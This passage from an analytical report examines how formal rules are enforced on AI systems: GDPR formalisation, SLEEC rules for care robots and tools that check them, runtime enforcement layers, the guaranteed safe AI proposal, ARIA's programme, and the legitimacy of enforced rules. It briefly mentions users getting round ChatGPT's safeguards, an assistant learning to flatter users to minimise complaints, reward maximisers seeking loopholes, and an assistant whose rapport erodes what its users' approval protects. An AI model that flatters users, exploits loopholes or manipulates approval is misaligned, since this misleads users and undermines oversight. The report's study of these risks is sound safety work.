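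Language models also formalize clear rules best. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had models draft formal GDPR rules, which other models and then people checked. The drafts were most reliable for rules with explicit trigger conditions, and failed on absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties that people break by omission. Most failures came from how the models had abstracted the law, not from faulty logic. Companies that use AI to translate their own policies face the same risk, but they can clarify what they meant.

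*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a method for deciding which requirements belong in an enforcement layer. The method was designed for AI agents and governance standards, not for the GDPR. The designer first extracts the aim of a requirement and rewrites it as a concrete control, which specifies the actor, the action, what it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence to keep and the person responsible. The designer then scores the control on six criteria. The last two columns of this table apply those criteria to the GDPR.

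| Criterion | Favours runtime enforcement if | Consent before a marketing email | Weighing a legitimate interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | Prevention must come first | Yes | Often |
| Observability | Software has the relevant facts beforehand | Yes, in the consent log | Only partly |
| Determinacy | The rule is crisp | Yes | No |
| Judgement | Little social or ethical judgement is needed | Yes, once someone has defined marketing | No |
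| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Yes | Often |
| Evidence | Logs show clearly what happened and why | Yes | They show the decision but not whether it was right |

The designer uses the scores to assign the control to the system's design, runtime enforcement or later audit, then names its evidence and owner. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, a rule requiring human approval for purchases above €5,000 scores high. A requirement that the ranking of suppliers be "fair, explainable, and contestable" scores low, so Koch assigns it to audits, human review and the design of the ranking.

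The criteria can conflict. For example, disclosing members' details to a sponsor may be impossible to undo, which favours acting beforehand, but no clear rule settles whether the disclosure is lawful. By default, Koch's method escalates ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person, which seems right here. The method has no weights or cut-off scores, and Koch has not tested it on a deployed system. Its most useful feature for the GDPR may be the named owner, because someone would be accountable for labelling marketing a legitimate interest.

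### When the law changes

The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the AI Act, and rules on cookies and data sharing (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their negotiating position on the data protection and privacy rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament before the law could change.

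White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU member states want to keep the current definition of personal data, add standards for pseudonymised data and streamline AI training. The privacy campaign group noyb objects in *AI* that this position creates "massive loopholes for AI".

Such amendments could change what an enforcer does without changing its formulas. Both of Basin and colleagues' formulas depend on the event `PersonalData`. If lawmakers narrowed the definition of personal data, the same formulas would apply to fewer records, and engineers would have to change how the program labels its data. The Commission's proposal would also confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI. For a company using C-Trace, that could mean adding one purpose to a list.

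*Refinement of Legal Specifications in the Lex Programming Language* (Degelo, 2025) extends Lex, the ETH group's more readable language for legal rules. The extension lets engineers write a general version of a law once and adapt it to each system with a short addition. A case study does this for the EU's ePrivacy Directive and a ticketing platform. This makes updates easier to manage because experts could revise the general version when a law changes, though somebody would still have to check each adaptation.

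Court rulings are easier to miss because they can change how a law applies without changing its text. Under the tennis ruling, a company that had followed the Dutch regulator and blocked every purely commercial use without consent would have been enforcing a stricter rule than the GDPR required.

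## Rules for care robots, drawn up with experts and the people affected

Legislation rarely settles how a care robot should treat the person it looks after, for example whether it should open the curtains while that person is undressed. Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have developed a method for writing rules for such situations in discussion with ethicists, lawyers, engineers, carers and users. They call these SLEEC rules because they state social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. The researchers expect wide participation to align the rules with the values of the people affected, but the published studies relied almost entirely on experts.

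### From a principle to a rule about curtains

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a robot that helps people dress. The participants start with broad principles such as autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm. Software cannot test directly whether an action respects autonomy, so the participants choose a proxy, something concrete that stands in for the principle. One proxy for autonomy is following the user's instructions. The participants then match the proxy to things the robot can do, such as recognising speech and operating the curtains, and write a first rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

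Next they look for ways this rule could conflict with another principle. Open curtains would expose an undressed user, so they add an exception in which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. That refusal might upset the user, so they add that the robot opens the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed. They continue until nobody raises a new concern or further work no longer adds confidence. Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure they have found every exception.

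The finished rule ranks relief from distress above privacy, and privacy above autonomy. The participants themselves have to judge that ranking. The rule also applies whatever the cause of the distress, so if an undressed user is upset because of pain and asks for the curtains to be opened, the robot opens them.

SLEEC rules share a simple form:

```
when trigger (and condition)
then response, within a time limit
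unless exception, then a different response
```

A response can also be a ban on doing something for a certain time.

### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the method to ALMI, a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps its user cook and calls for help in an emergency. With the names changed, two of its rules are:

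```
Fall rule:   when person_on_floor then call_for_help within 4 min
             unless person_does_not_agree then no_call for 4 min
Smoke rule:  when smoke_alarm then call_for_help within 2 min
```

Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and tells the robot not to call anyone. The fall rule forbids a call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the smoke rule requires a call by 12:03, so the robot must break one of the rules. The same conflict arises whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes after the fall.

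Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The robot could then call at 12:02 and comply with both rules. But the rules still conflict if the alarm sounded at 11:58:30 and the robot had not yet called when the user fell, because the smoke rule requires a call by 12:00:30 and the ban lasts until 12:01. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids this conflict.

The shorter ban also protects the user's refusal for only a minute. From 12:01, no rule stops the robot from calling against the user's wishes, even if there is no fire. It seems better to let a smoke alarm override the refusal and otherwise keep the longer ban. Calinescu and colleagues do give the alarm priority when they describe how the robot would apply the rules at runtime.

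The flaw in the fall rule is worse because the robot may not call for help without the person's agreement. An unconscious person cannot agree, so the robot cannot call for the person who most needs help. The repaired version forbids calling without agreement only if the person is responsive. To apply it, the robot needs a new ability to check responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person answers.

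| Person on the floor | Original fall rule | Repaired fall rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Refuses | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Is unconscious | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Is confused and refuses | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |

The last row matters because the robot's intended users have cognitive impairments. Suppose the participants add a rule that the robot must call within four minutes for anyone on the floor who seems confused. This would conflict with the ban under the original fall rule whenever a confused person refused, but under the repaired rule the robot can comply with both by waiting a minute and then calling. An automated check would find no conflict, even though the robot would still be overriding the refusal after the wait.

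The robot would also sometimes mistake a clear-headed person for a confused one and call against that person's considered wishes. How many such mistakes to accept in order to help more people who really are confused is a question about values. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) study a similar choice between autonomy and preventing harm when a robot gives medication. The right action in that case also depends on how urgent the medication is.

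### Automated checks

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that translates SLEEC rules into logic and searches them for problems. Let $R$ be a set of rules and $\mathcal{L}(R)$ the set of event sequences that comply with every rule in $R$. The participants also list concerns, which are things that should never happen, and purposes, which are things the robot must be able to do. Let $\mathcal{L}(c)$ be the set of sequences in which a concern $c$ occurs, and $\mathcal{L}(p)$ the set in which a purpose $p$ occurs.

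| Problem | What the tool looks for |
|---|---|
| Conflict | The robot can reach, without breaking a rule, a situation in which it must break one |
| Redundancy | Removing rule $r$ allows nothing new: $\mathcal{L}(R \setminus r) \subseteq \mathcal{L}(R)$ |
| Gap | Some compliant sequence contains a concern: $\mathcal{L}(R) \cap \mathcal{L}(c) \neq \emptyset$ |
| Over-restriction | No compliant sequence achieves a purpose: $\mathcal{L}(R) \cap \mathcal{L}(p) = \emptyset$ |

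The ban on calling for an unconscious person is an over-restriction. For redundancy, suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and two others require it to acknowledge the request at once and open the curtains within 20 minutes of acknowledging it. The first rule is redundant, but it would matter again if somebody changed the 20 minutes to 40.

*ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, a page in the Normative Requirements Repository, an online collection of rule sets, describes a gap in an earlier smoke rule. The rule gave the robot five minutes to call, but the participants had listed a delay of more than two minutes as a concern. They fixed the gap by adding a two-minute rule.

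*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts before looking for gaps, because the search for gaps leaves out situations in which rules conflict. Redundancies come last because they are the least serious problem.

Feng and colleagues tested the tool on 233 rules from nine projects, including care robots, a hospital triage system and a drone that treats diseased trees. Each analysis took less than a minute on a laptop. The participants had already reviewed the rules by hand, but the tool still found:

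- 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations
- 8 redundancies
- 2 over-restrictions
- 38 gaps, with at least one in every project

(These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62.) No rule conflicted with the others in every situation, probably because the manual review had caught such obvious errors. The 20 conflicts were much harder to spot. Each depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions the robot could measure. The participants added a rule in about 60 percent of the repairs.

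This is good evidence that manual review misses problems, though the study did not compare the tool with other methods. The tool cannot detect every kind of situational conflict, so finding none does not prove that none exist. It finds gaps only in relation to concerns somebody has listed. It also reported six gaps that the participants rejected as spurious, and deciding which gaps were real sometimes took long discussion. In one case, they debated whether it was bad to let patients disconnect the sensors that monitor their health.

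A related tool checks the robot's design against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which ALMI finishes fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall. The tool produced a sequence in which the call came five minutes after the fall, a minute too late.

### Applying the rules while the robot runs

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built an enforcement layer for SLEEC rules. Their example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre that guides patients with diabetes through exercise and meals. The robot's nine rules cover matters such as privacy, snacks and access to medical data.

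The layer has three main parts, all outside the robot's control software. A monitor translates sensor readings into the conditions the rules use, for instance by classifying a room at 26°C or above as too warm. When a condition changes, an enforcer evaluates the rules and returns any obligations, such as alerting the nurse. An executor turns these into tasks and sends them to the robot, which performs them instead of what it had planned.

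The payments gate checks each proposed action, whereas this layer responds to situations, so it can make the robot do things as well as stop it. If a patient asks for food between meals, the robot normally explains why the patient has to wait. If the patient's glucose is low, it provides an approved snack and tells the nurse. But the layer does nothing about a harmful action unless somebody has written a rule for that situation. It also relies on the robot to carry out the obligations.

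De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 tests with random combinations of conditions, and the layer returned the obligation that the rules required every time. The robot received the obligation an average of 76.1 milliseconds after a change in conditions, and never more than 104 milliseconds after. Evaluating the nine rules, which have 23 clauses in total, took less than 2 milliseconds of that time. In further tests with artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but was still only about 300 milliseconds at around 300 clauses.

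So the delay is not a practical problem. But the tests simulated both the robot's sensors and its actions, so they did not measure whether a robot can recognise pain or distress. The researchers also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot. That prototype does not yet support time limits, so it could not enforce ALMI's fall rule as written.

The rule they demonstrated applies when a patient stops exercising. Normally the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

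1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages the patient.
2. If it has already done so, it asks how the patient wants to continue.
3. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse.

The layer checks an exception only if all the earlier ones apply. Suppose a patient stops early with a knee injury, and the robot has not yet encouraged them. The first exception applies but the second does not, so the robot encourages the injured patient to carry on.

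De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions and to help the robot distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem. They add that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe problems. In the version of the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the last exception that applies seems to take effect whether or not earlier ones apply. Under that reading, the same text would make the robot stop the session and alert the nurse. The 750 tests could not show which reading is better for patients, because their expected answers came from the first reading.

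### Who took part

Townsend and colleagues want the discussion to include users, carers, health practitioners, advocacy groups and members of the public, as well as ethicists, lawyers and engineers. The published studies drew on a much narrower range of people. In the study of 233 rules, an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules. All eight co-authored the paper, although they worked separately from the co-authors who developed the tool. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which presents an improved version of the tool, reports a preliminary study with eight participants and an evaluation with four.

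Four people wrote the ALMI rules. The Normative Requirements Repository lists their fields as computer science, engineering, psychology, and moral psychology with law. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona had helped the project choose two of the robot's tasks, cooking and emergency calls, but the repository lists no user or carer among the people who wrote the rules.

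For the rehabilitation robot, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed a convenience sample of four computing academics who had published on SLEEC methods. The researchers interviewed no patients or nurses, although the rules determine when the robot refuses a patient food and when it calls a nurse.

These groups were adequate for testing software, but they provide little support for the rules themselves. A philosopher can explain why a refusal matters, but a nurse is more likely to know how often people insist they are fine after a bad fall. Researchers can also ask the people affected. Bedaf, de Witte and colleagues' *What are the preferred characteristics of a service robot for the elderly* used focus groups in several countries to ask older adults and caregivers how an existing robot should behave.

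Researchers would still influence the rules if they invited more people, because they choose whom to invite and what to do with the answers. De Sanctis and colleagues adopted an expert's suggestion only when all the authors agreed. They acknowledge that their rules may be incomplete and that the experts' opinions may have affected the results. They respond that they revised the rules repeatedly, and that the last expert suggested only minor changes. This is some evidence that the rules had become clearer, but a nurse might have raised different problems.

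### When participants disagree

The four experts disagreed about a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought the rule protected autonomy. One considered it a legal requirement that did not promote autonomy, and the researchers adopted this view. Their decision changed only the principle attached to the rule, not the robot's behaviour. They would have needed a better way to settle a disagreement that did affect behaviour, such as whether to call an ambulance for someone who refuses one.

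Townsend and colleagues expect some disagreements to remain and do not consider this a failure. Discussion can still clarify the problem, and the participants can agree on a policy for cases they cannot resolve. This is reasonable, but the participants may also disagree about the policy.

Calinescu and colleagues accept that disagreement may end a project and consider this a good outcome because it prevents the release of a robot that could violate people's norms. But cancelling a project can also do harm. Two groups might disagree about what the robot should do after a refusal but agree that it should call for help when someone is unconscious. If their disagreement ends the project, the robot will never make that call. Calinescu and colleagues say that better methods are still needed for negotiating such conflicts and for deciding when a set of rules is sufficient.

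### Consistent rules that leave someone on the floor

Participants can also agree on a bad rule. In the repository's version of ALMI, the tool found a conflict involving the fall rule, and the participants replaced that rule with three others. The robot must ask a fallen person whether to call for help. If the person does not agree, it must not call emergency services and must not inform the caregiver.

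An unconscious person still cannot agree, so the robot may not alert anyone, even though the repository presents the new rules as resolving the conflict. Those rules also no longer require the robot to call when the person does agree. The participants had listed a related concern, that the robot might not call for someone on the floor when the risk was high, but they removed it as spurious.

The later paper by Calinescu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, corrected the problem with unconscious people. The check for over-restriction can expose this flaw only if somebody specifies that the robot must be able to call for help when a person is unresponsive. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates SLEEC rules into classical logic, likewise says that an ethical review of the whole system remains essential.

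De Sanctis and colleagues point out that the rules in their layer can be adapted to individual users. A future version could let the user negotiate an obligation with the robot. For falls, it would be better to ask beforehand, so that a user could decide while well whether the robot should call for help if they later refuse it but seem confused. This would give the user a more direct say than a panel of experts can. It would not settle what the robot should do about the smoke alarm in a block of flats, because a fire there also endangers the neighbours.

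## Guaranteed safe AI: a specification for general-purpose systems

The rules for care robots cover situations that people anticipated, such as a fall or a smoke alarm. A general-purpose assistant may do anything from giving medical advice to writing software, so nobody can work through its situations one by one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to give AI systems, eventually including general ones, a mathematical guarantee of safety. The 17 co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The guarantee requires a formal definition of "safe", which becomes much harder to write as a system's tasks become more general.

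### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. A safety specification defines which results are acceptable. A verifier establishes how well the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

The payments gate needed almost no world model, because its rule was about the payments themselves. But many safety rules are about consequences. For example, whether a new molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that do not appear in a request to make it.

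Formally, let $\pi$ be the AI's policy, which is the way it chooses actions from what it has observed, and let $m$ be the world model. The specification $\psi$ gives each such pair a number between 0 and 1, and the system is acceptable if the number falls within a permitted set. For a delivery robot, the requirement might be

$$\psi(\pi, m) = P_m(\text{no serious injury within a year}) \ge 0.999999.$$

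Ideally the verifier proves that the bound holds. If it cannot, it may produce an estimate that gets closer to the truth with more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. They place ordinary testing near the bottom because it cannot rule out failures that nobody found. They note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

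The AI's outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them, which makes the verifier an enforcement layer. It can approve outputs in advance, with a proof that covers all of them, or check each one as it is produced. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If such signs appear, the proof may no longer apply, and a trusted backup should bring the system to a safe state, as the backup manoeuvre does for the F-16.

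### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of specification by how much safety each would provide if achieved. The right-hand column adds an example of each.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A chatbot released without any safety rule |
| 1 | Human judges follow their intuitions | Testers rate a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe |
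| 2 | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Google's judge applies the rule about quarterly results |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The altitude floor in the F-16 tests |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks define some terms | "Stay 2 metres from pedestrians", where a network recognises pedestrians |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | Rules that AWS's Greenlight drafts, if staff check every one |
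| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A complete formal definition of harm |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | None exists |

A lower level is sometimes better in practice. For example, a correct altitude floor protects people more than a formal definition of harm with a serious mistake in it.

There are several ways to obtain a specification. Engineers routinely write one by hand for an automatic controller. It often helps to specify the whole system instead of its parts. For example, engineers can formally define a collision, even though nobody can formally define which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian.

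Developers can also try to learn a specification from people's choices, but different preferences can produce the same choices. A traveller who always books the cheapest flight may care only about money, or may never have looked at the others. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that for most kinds of data, even an unlimited amount would not be enough to tell such preferences apart. The learned specification is also usually unreadable, so nobody can audit it.

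Another option is a deliberately strict rule, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. This would rule out many harms, but also much of what makes an assistant useful.

AI could help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates differ. For the care robot, a model might have found that the original and repaired fall rules give different results when the person is unconscious, but someone would still have to decide which result was right.

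### From a list of pathogens to "do no harm"

One of the easier tasks in the paper is building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Experts list the forbidden sequences, and the machine compares each order with the list. The experts may disagree about what belongs on the list, but once they settle that, the check gives a yes-or-no answer for every order.

A broader rule for the same machine is much harder to specify. Another of the paper's example rules would reject any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical. No list can cover every such sequence, so the verifier needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

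A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is harder still. Ibuprofen is reasonable advice for most people with back pain but dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer, and the user may not mention the ulcer. The rule could instead forbid advice the AI believes is harmful, but there is no reliable way to tell what an AI believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

A developer could replace harm with something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but an assistant that minimises complaints may learn to tell users what they want to hear. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

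### Choosing a baseline, a time horizon and a risk

The paper offers a starting point for a formal definition of harm. It gives each outcome a utility, which is a score from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is, and sets a default utility $d$ for what is normal in the situation. An action that leads to outcome $o$ causes harm if

$$u(o) < d \quad\text{and some alternative action would have led to } o' \text{ with } u(o') > u(o).$$

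Suppose a patient's outcome would score 0.4 without treatment, 0.6 with drug A and 0.8 with drug B, and the assistant recommends drug A. If the default is 0.5, the assistant has done no harm. If the default is 0.7, roughly what a good doctor might achieve, the same advice is harmful, because the outcome falls below the default and drug B would have been better.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a UK research programme, Ammann gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. By that standard, drug A is an improvement. But if the assistant has replaced a doctor who would have prescribed drug B, the patient has lost something the comparison leaves out. The choice of baseline matters a great deal to patients, and it cannot be settled by proof. Somebody also has to put pain, money and years of life on the same scale. Dalrymple and colleagues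 describe covering all this in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

The specification also needs a time horizon. Drug B may look better after a month and worse after ten years. A longer horizon captures more harm but leaves more time for the world model to go wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a proof that the system is safe in the model supports a real-world probability of at least

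$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, the chance of finishing without an error is about 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. The time limit makes each proof easier. But advice that the assistant gives during a one-week deployment can cause side effects years later, so the period in which the AI acts and the period over which its effects count need separate limits.

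Finally, somebody has to choose the acceptable risk. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, "ideally" chosen through collective deliberation. The criteria could set a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of each size, with much lower limits for disasters than for minor injuries. Writing the numbers down lets regulators and the public challenge them. Ammann's plan includes research on how groups could deliberate about risk and on bargaining methods for combining their preferences. Someone must still decide who takes part, and a dangerous pathogen could harm people far outside the country that makes that decision.

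### If the world model is wrong

As in the F-16 tests, the guarantee depends on the model being right, and people are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours for each person, without predicting which will occur, and requiring the AI to be safe under all of them. A self-driving car would have to be safe whether a pedestrian waits, walks or runs. This makes the guarantee more robust but also more restrictive. If the range includes jumping in front of the car at any moment, the car may never be allowed to move.

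They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model at all by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty, as the formula with $\epsilon$ does. That is right in principle, but someone has to estimate $\epsilon$. Past errors are a poor guide to it in new situations, where a general-purpose system most needs the guarantee.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would have to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a dangerous plan has to work along only one course of events, whereas the guarantee has to cover all of them. People might also be unable to read the AI's own model.

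The best reply from proponents of guaranteed safe AI is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. An auditor can dispute a written assumption about how pedestrians move, but can't easily find the same assumption inside a neural network. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models where they are feasible, but it doesn't show that the resulting probabilities are accurate.

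### Omitted values and fixed values

The specification may also leave out something important. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this danger but note that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what the AI should aim for. They also require a safety specification that an AI can satisfy completely. Once it has done so, it gains nothing by going further, whereas a system that maximises an unlimited reward always has a reason to look for loopholes. This helps, but the AI may still do its task in a harmful way that the specification permits.

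*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri 2026, first written in 2025) argues that even a good specification can fail after the AI starts to change the world. Suppose an assistant must get explicit approval before taking any important action. Over the years it builds a rapport with its users, who begin to approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets approval every time, but the approval no longer protects the users' independence. Whoever wrote the rule did not treat approval and independence separately because, at the time, requiring approval still protected independence.

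Spizzirri adds that data about what people choose cannot alone establish what anyone ought to choose, which raises the wider question of how to justify any rule. Spizzirri also draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the paper's definition of harm has a problem, because it scores every outcome on a single scale.

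A specification can partly avoid this by forbidding actions instead of ranking outcomes. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a rulebook with a partial order, in which some rules outrank others and some pairs have no ranking. If an action satisfies every rule, the car does not need to compare the rules. The difficulty returns when every available action breaks a rule. Spizzirri argues that the system must then use some weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person.

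None of this is an objection to formal proof, since a company that built the same fixed rule into an assistant without proving anything would have the same problem. Easier proofs and better world models would make verification easier and more accurate, but they would not repair the consent rule. Spizzirri objects to closed specifications, which no longer change in response to what they govern, but accepts that they are often adequate for bounded tools that somebody monitors from outside. The DNA synthesiser fits that description, provided that someone updates its list.

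Deploying a system for limited periods could let people revise the rules in its specification at each renewal, but each revision would need a new proof. The assistant's users may also be poor judges of whether the consent rule still works, because their trust in the assistant is part of the problem.

### What ARIA kept and what it dropped

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has provided £59 million in backing for the largest test of these ideas in this report, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as director. It originally aimed to show that powerful AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that checked its outputs against a formal specification, and to build agreement that such AI should be deployed only this way. By April 2025, nine teams were working on guarantees for safety-critical uses,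 according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled a planned second phase of work on physical systems. It had wanted this phase to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA says progress in AI has since falsified this hypothesis.

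Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In her plan, she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will run until the end of 2027 and now focuses on an open-source toolkit for proofs and on cybersecurity. By December 2026, ARIA had put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

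This is a sensible use of the money, and the 2024 paper predicted that narrow applications might succeed even if the most ambitious ones did not. But a firewall needs a level 3 specification. ARIA reports no general-purpose system with a guarantee against harm, and agreement on gatekeepers is no longer the programme's central aim. The programme has kept some work on who should choose the rules, with ARIA funding six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to connect specifications with social values.

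### Cheaper proofs

Software proofs used to take a huge amount of expert labor. According to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), experts needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, a rate of about 340 lines per person per year. AI now produces machine-checked proofs of major theorems, and it can do the same for software.

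Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 places where a program can receive input, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled processor and operating system.

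All three parts of the 2024 proposal appear here on a small scale. The world model is a model of the computer. The specification forbids crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, and a proof establishes that the code complies. A program that returned the wrong answer without any of these failures would also comply.

Ammann describes a proof with a more demanding specification. Researchers used AI to rewrite the compression library zlib and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The result is valuable, but a program that left every file unchanged would also meet this specification.

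Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a verification company, which has an interest in saying customers still need expert help, but the zlib rule supports their conclusion. Ammann likewise expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications, and Ammann's plan funds tools to help people inspect them.

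A mathematician who asks an AI to prove a famous conjecture can usually find the conjecture stated in the literature, but there is no agreed statement of what it means for an AI medical assistant to do no harm. If harm means leaving patients worse off than they would be with no treatment, a proof that the assistant does no harm would not show that patients do as well as they would with a good doctor.

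## What could justify an enforced rule

Whether an enforced rule, such as a ban on harmful medical advice, is justified depends on four separate questions:

- Does the formal rule match what its author meant?
- Is it a good rule?
- Did the author have the right to impose it?
- Can the people it affects contest or change it?

### A heating rule that fails one way at a time

Suppose the residents of an apartment building own it together, and software controls the heating in every flat. To save gas, they vote for a cap of 21°C between 11 pm and 6 am, and the software refuses any higher setting during those hours. A resident who needs a warmer room can apply to a committee, which must answer within a day. The residents can vote again at any time.

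This rule does well on all four questions. Each row below changes one thing about it.

| Change | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The programmer enters the hours in UTC, so in winter the cap runs from midnight to 7 am | The code doesn't match what the residents meant |
| The residents vote for 14°C | The rule is bad, because cold rooms endanger infants and frail people |
| The firm that services the boiler sets the 21°C cap without asking anyone | The firm had no right to impose it |
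| The vote also abolishes the committee and bars any change for ten years | Nobody can contest or change the rule |

In every row, the answers to the other three questions are still favourable, so a rule can pass three of these tests and fail the fourth.

The boiler firm's case is the most disputable. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, the philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes between a state being justified and being legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he thinks a state is justified if having one is morally better than having none, but a particular state gains the right to make people obey only through their actual consent. By the same reasoning, a sensible cap gives the boiler firm no authority over the residents. The distinction also explains the unease about DJI's old no-fly zones, which were often sensible but came from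 a company with no public mandate.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, tied the two questions more closely together. He argued that directives have authority over people who would act better on their own reasons by following them than by judging each case themselves. If the residents want lower bills and the firm knows the boiler far better than they do, the firm's cap might pass that test. Critics such as David Estlund object that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. Raz answers that the objection shows knowledge isn't enough for authority, but doesn't show it is unnecessary.

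Raz's account fits the F-16's automatic recovery well, because an unconscious pilot has every reason to pull up but can't. Simmons's requirement of actual consent would disqualify most rules that affect strangers. Hume objected similarly to consent theories of the state, arguing that hardly any state began with consent.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a practical test for recourse. A person affected by a decision should be able to see how to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy. How quickly the reconsideration must happen depends on the harm. A committee that answers within a day is fast enough when a resident wants a warmer bedroom next week, but a resident whose baby is cold tonight needs an answer sooner.

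### The regress argument

None of the four questions is about whether the software works. The following argument explains why working software cannot answer them:

1. Enforcement guarantees, at most, that behaviour conforms to a given rule.
2. Conformity to a rule does not show that the rule is adequate.
3. Any test of whether the rule is adequate applies a further standard.
4. Therefore, enforcement cannot justify its own rule.

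Even strong advocates of enforcement accept the first premise. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that the right architecture can guarantee "with mathematical certainty" that an AI system enforces its policy, but places legitimacy and contestability outside its scope. The 14°C cap illustrates the second premise, because enforcing it perfectly would only ensure that the building stayed cold.

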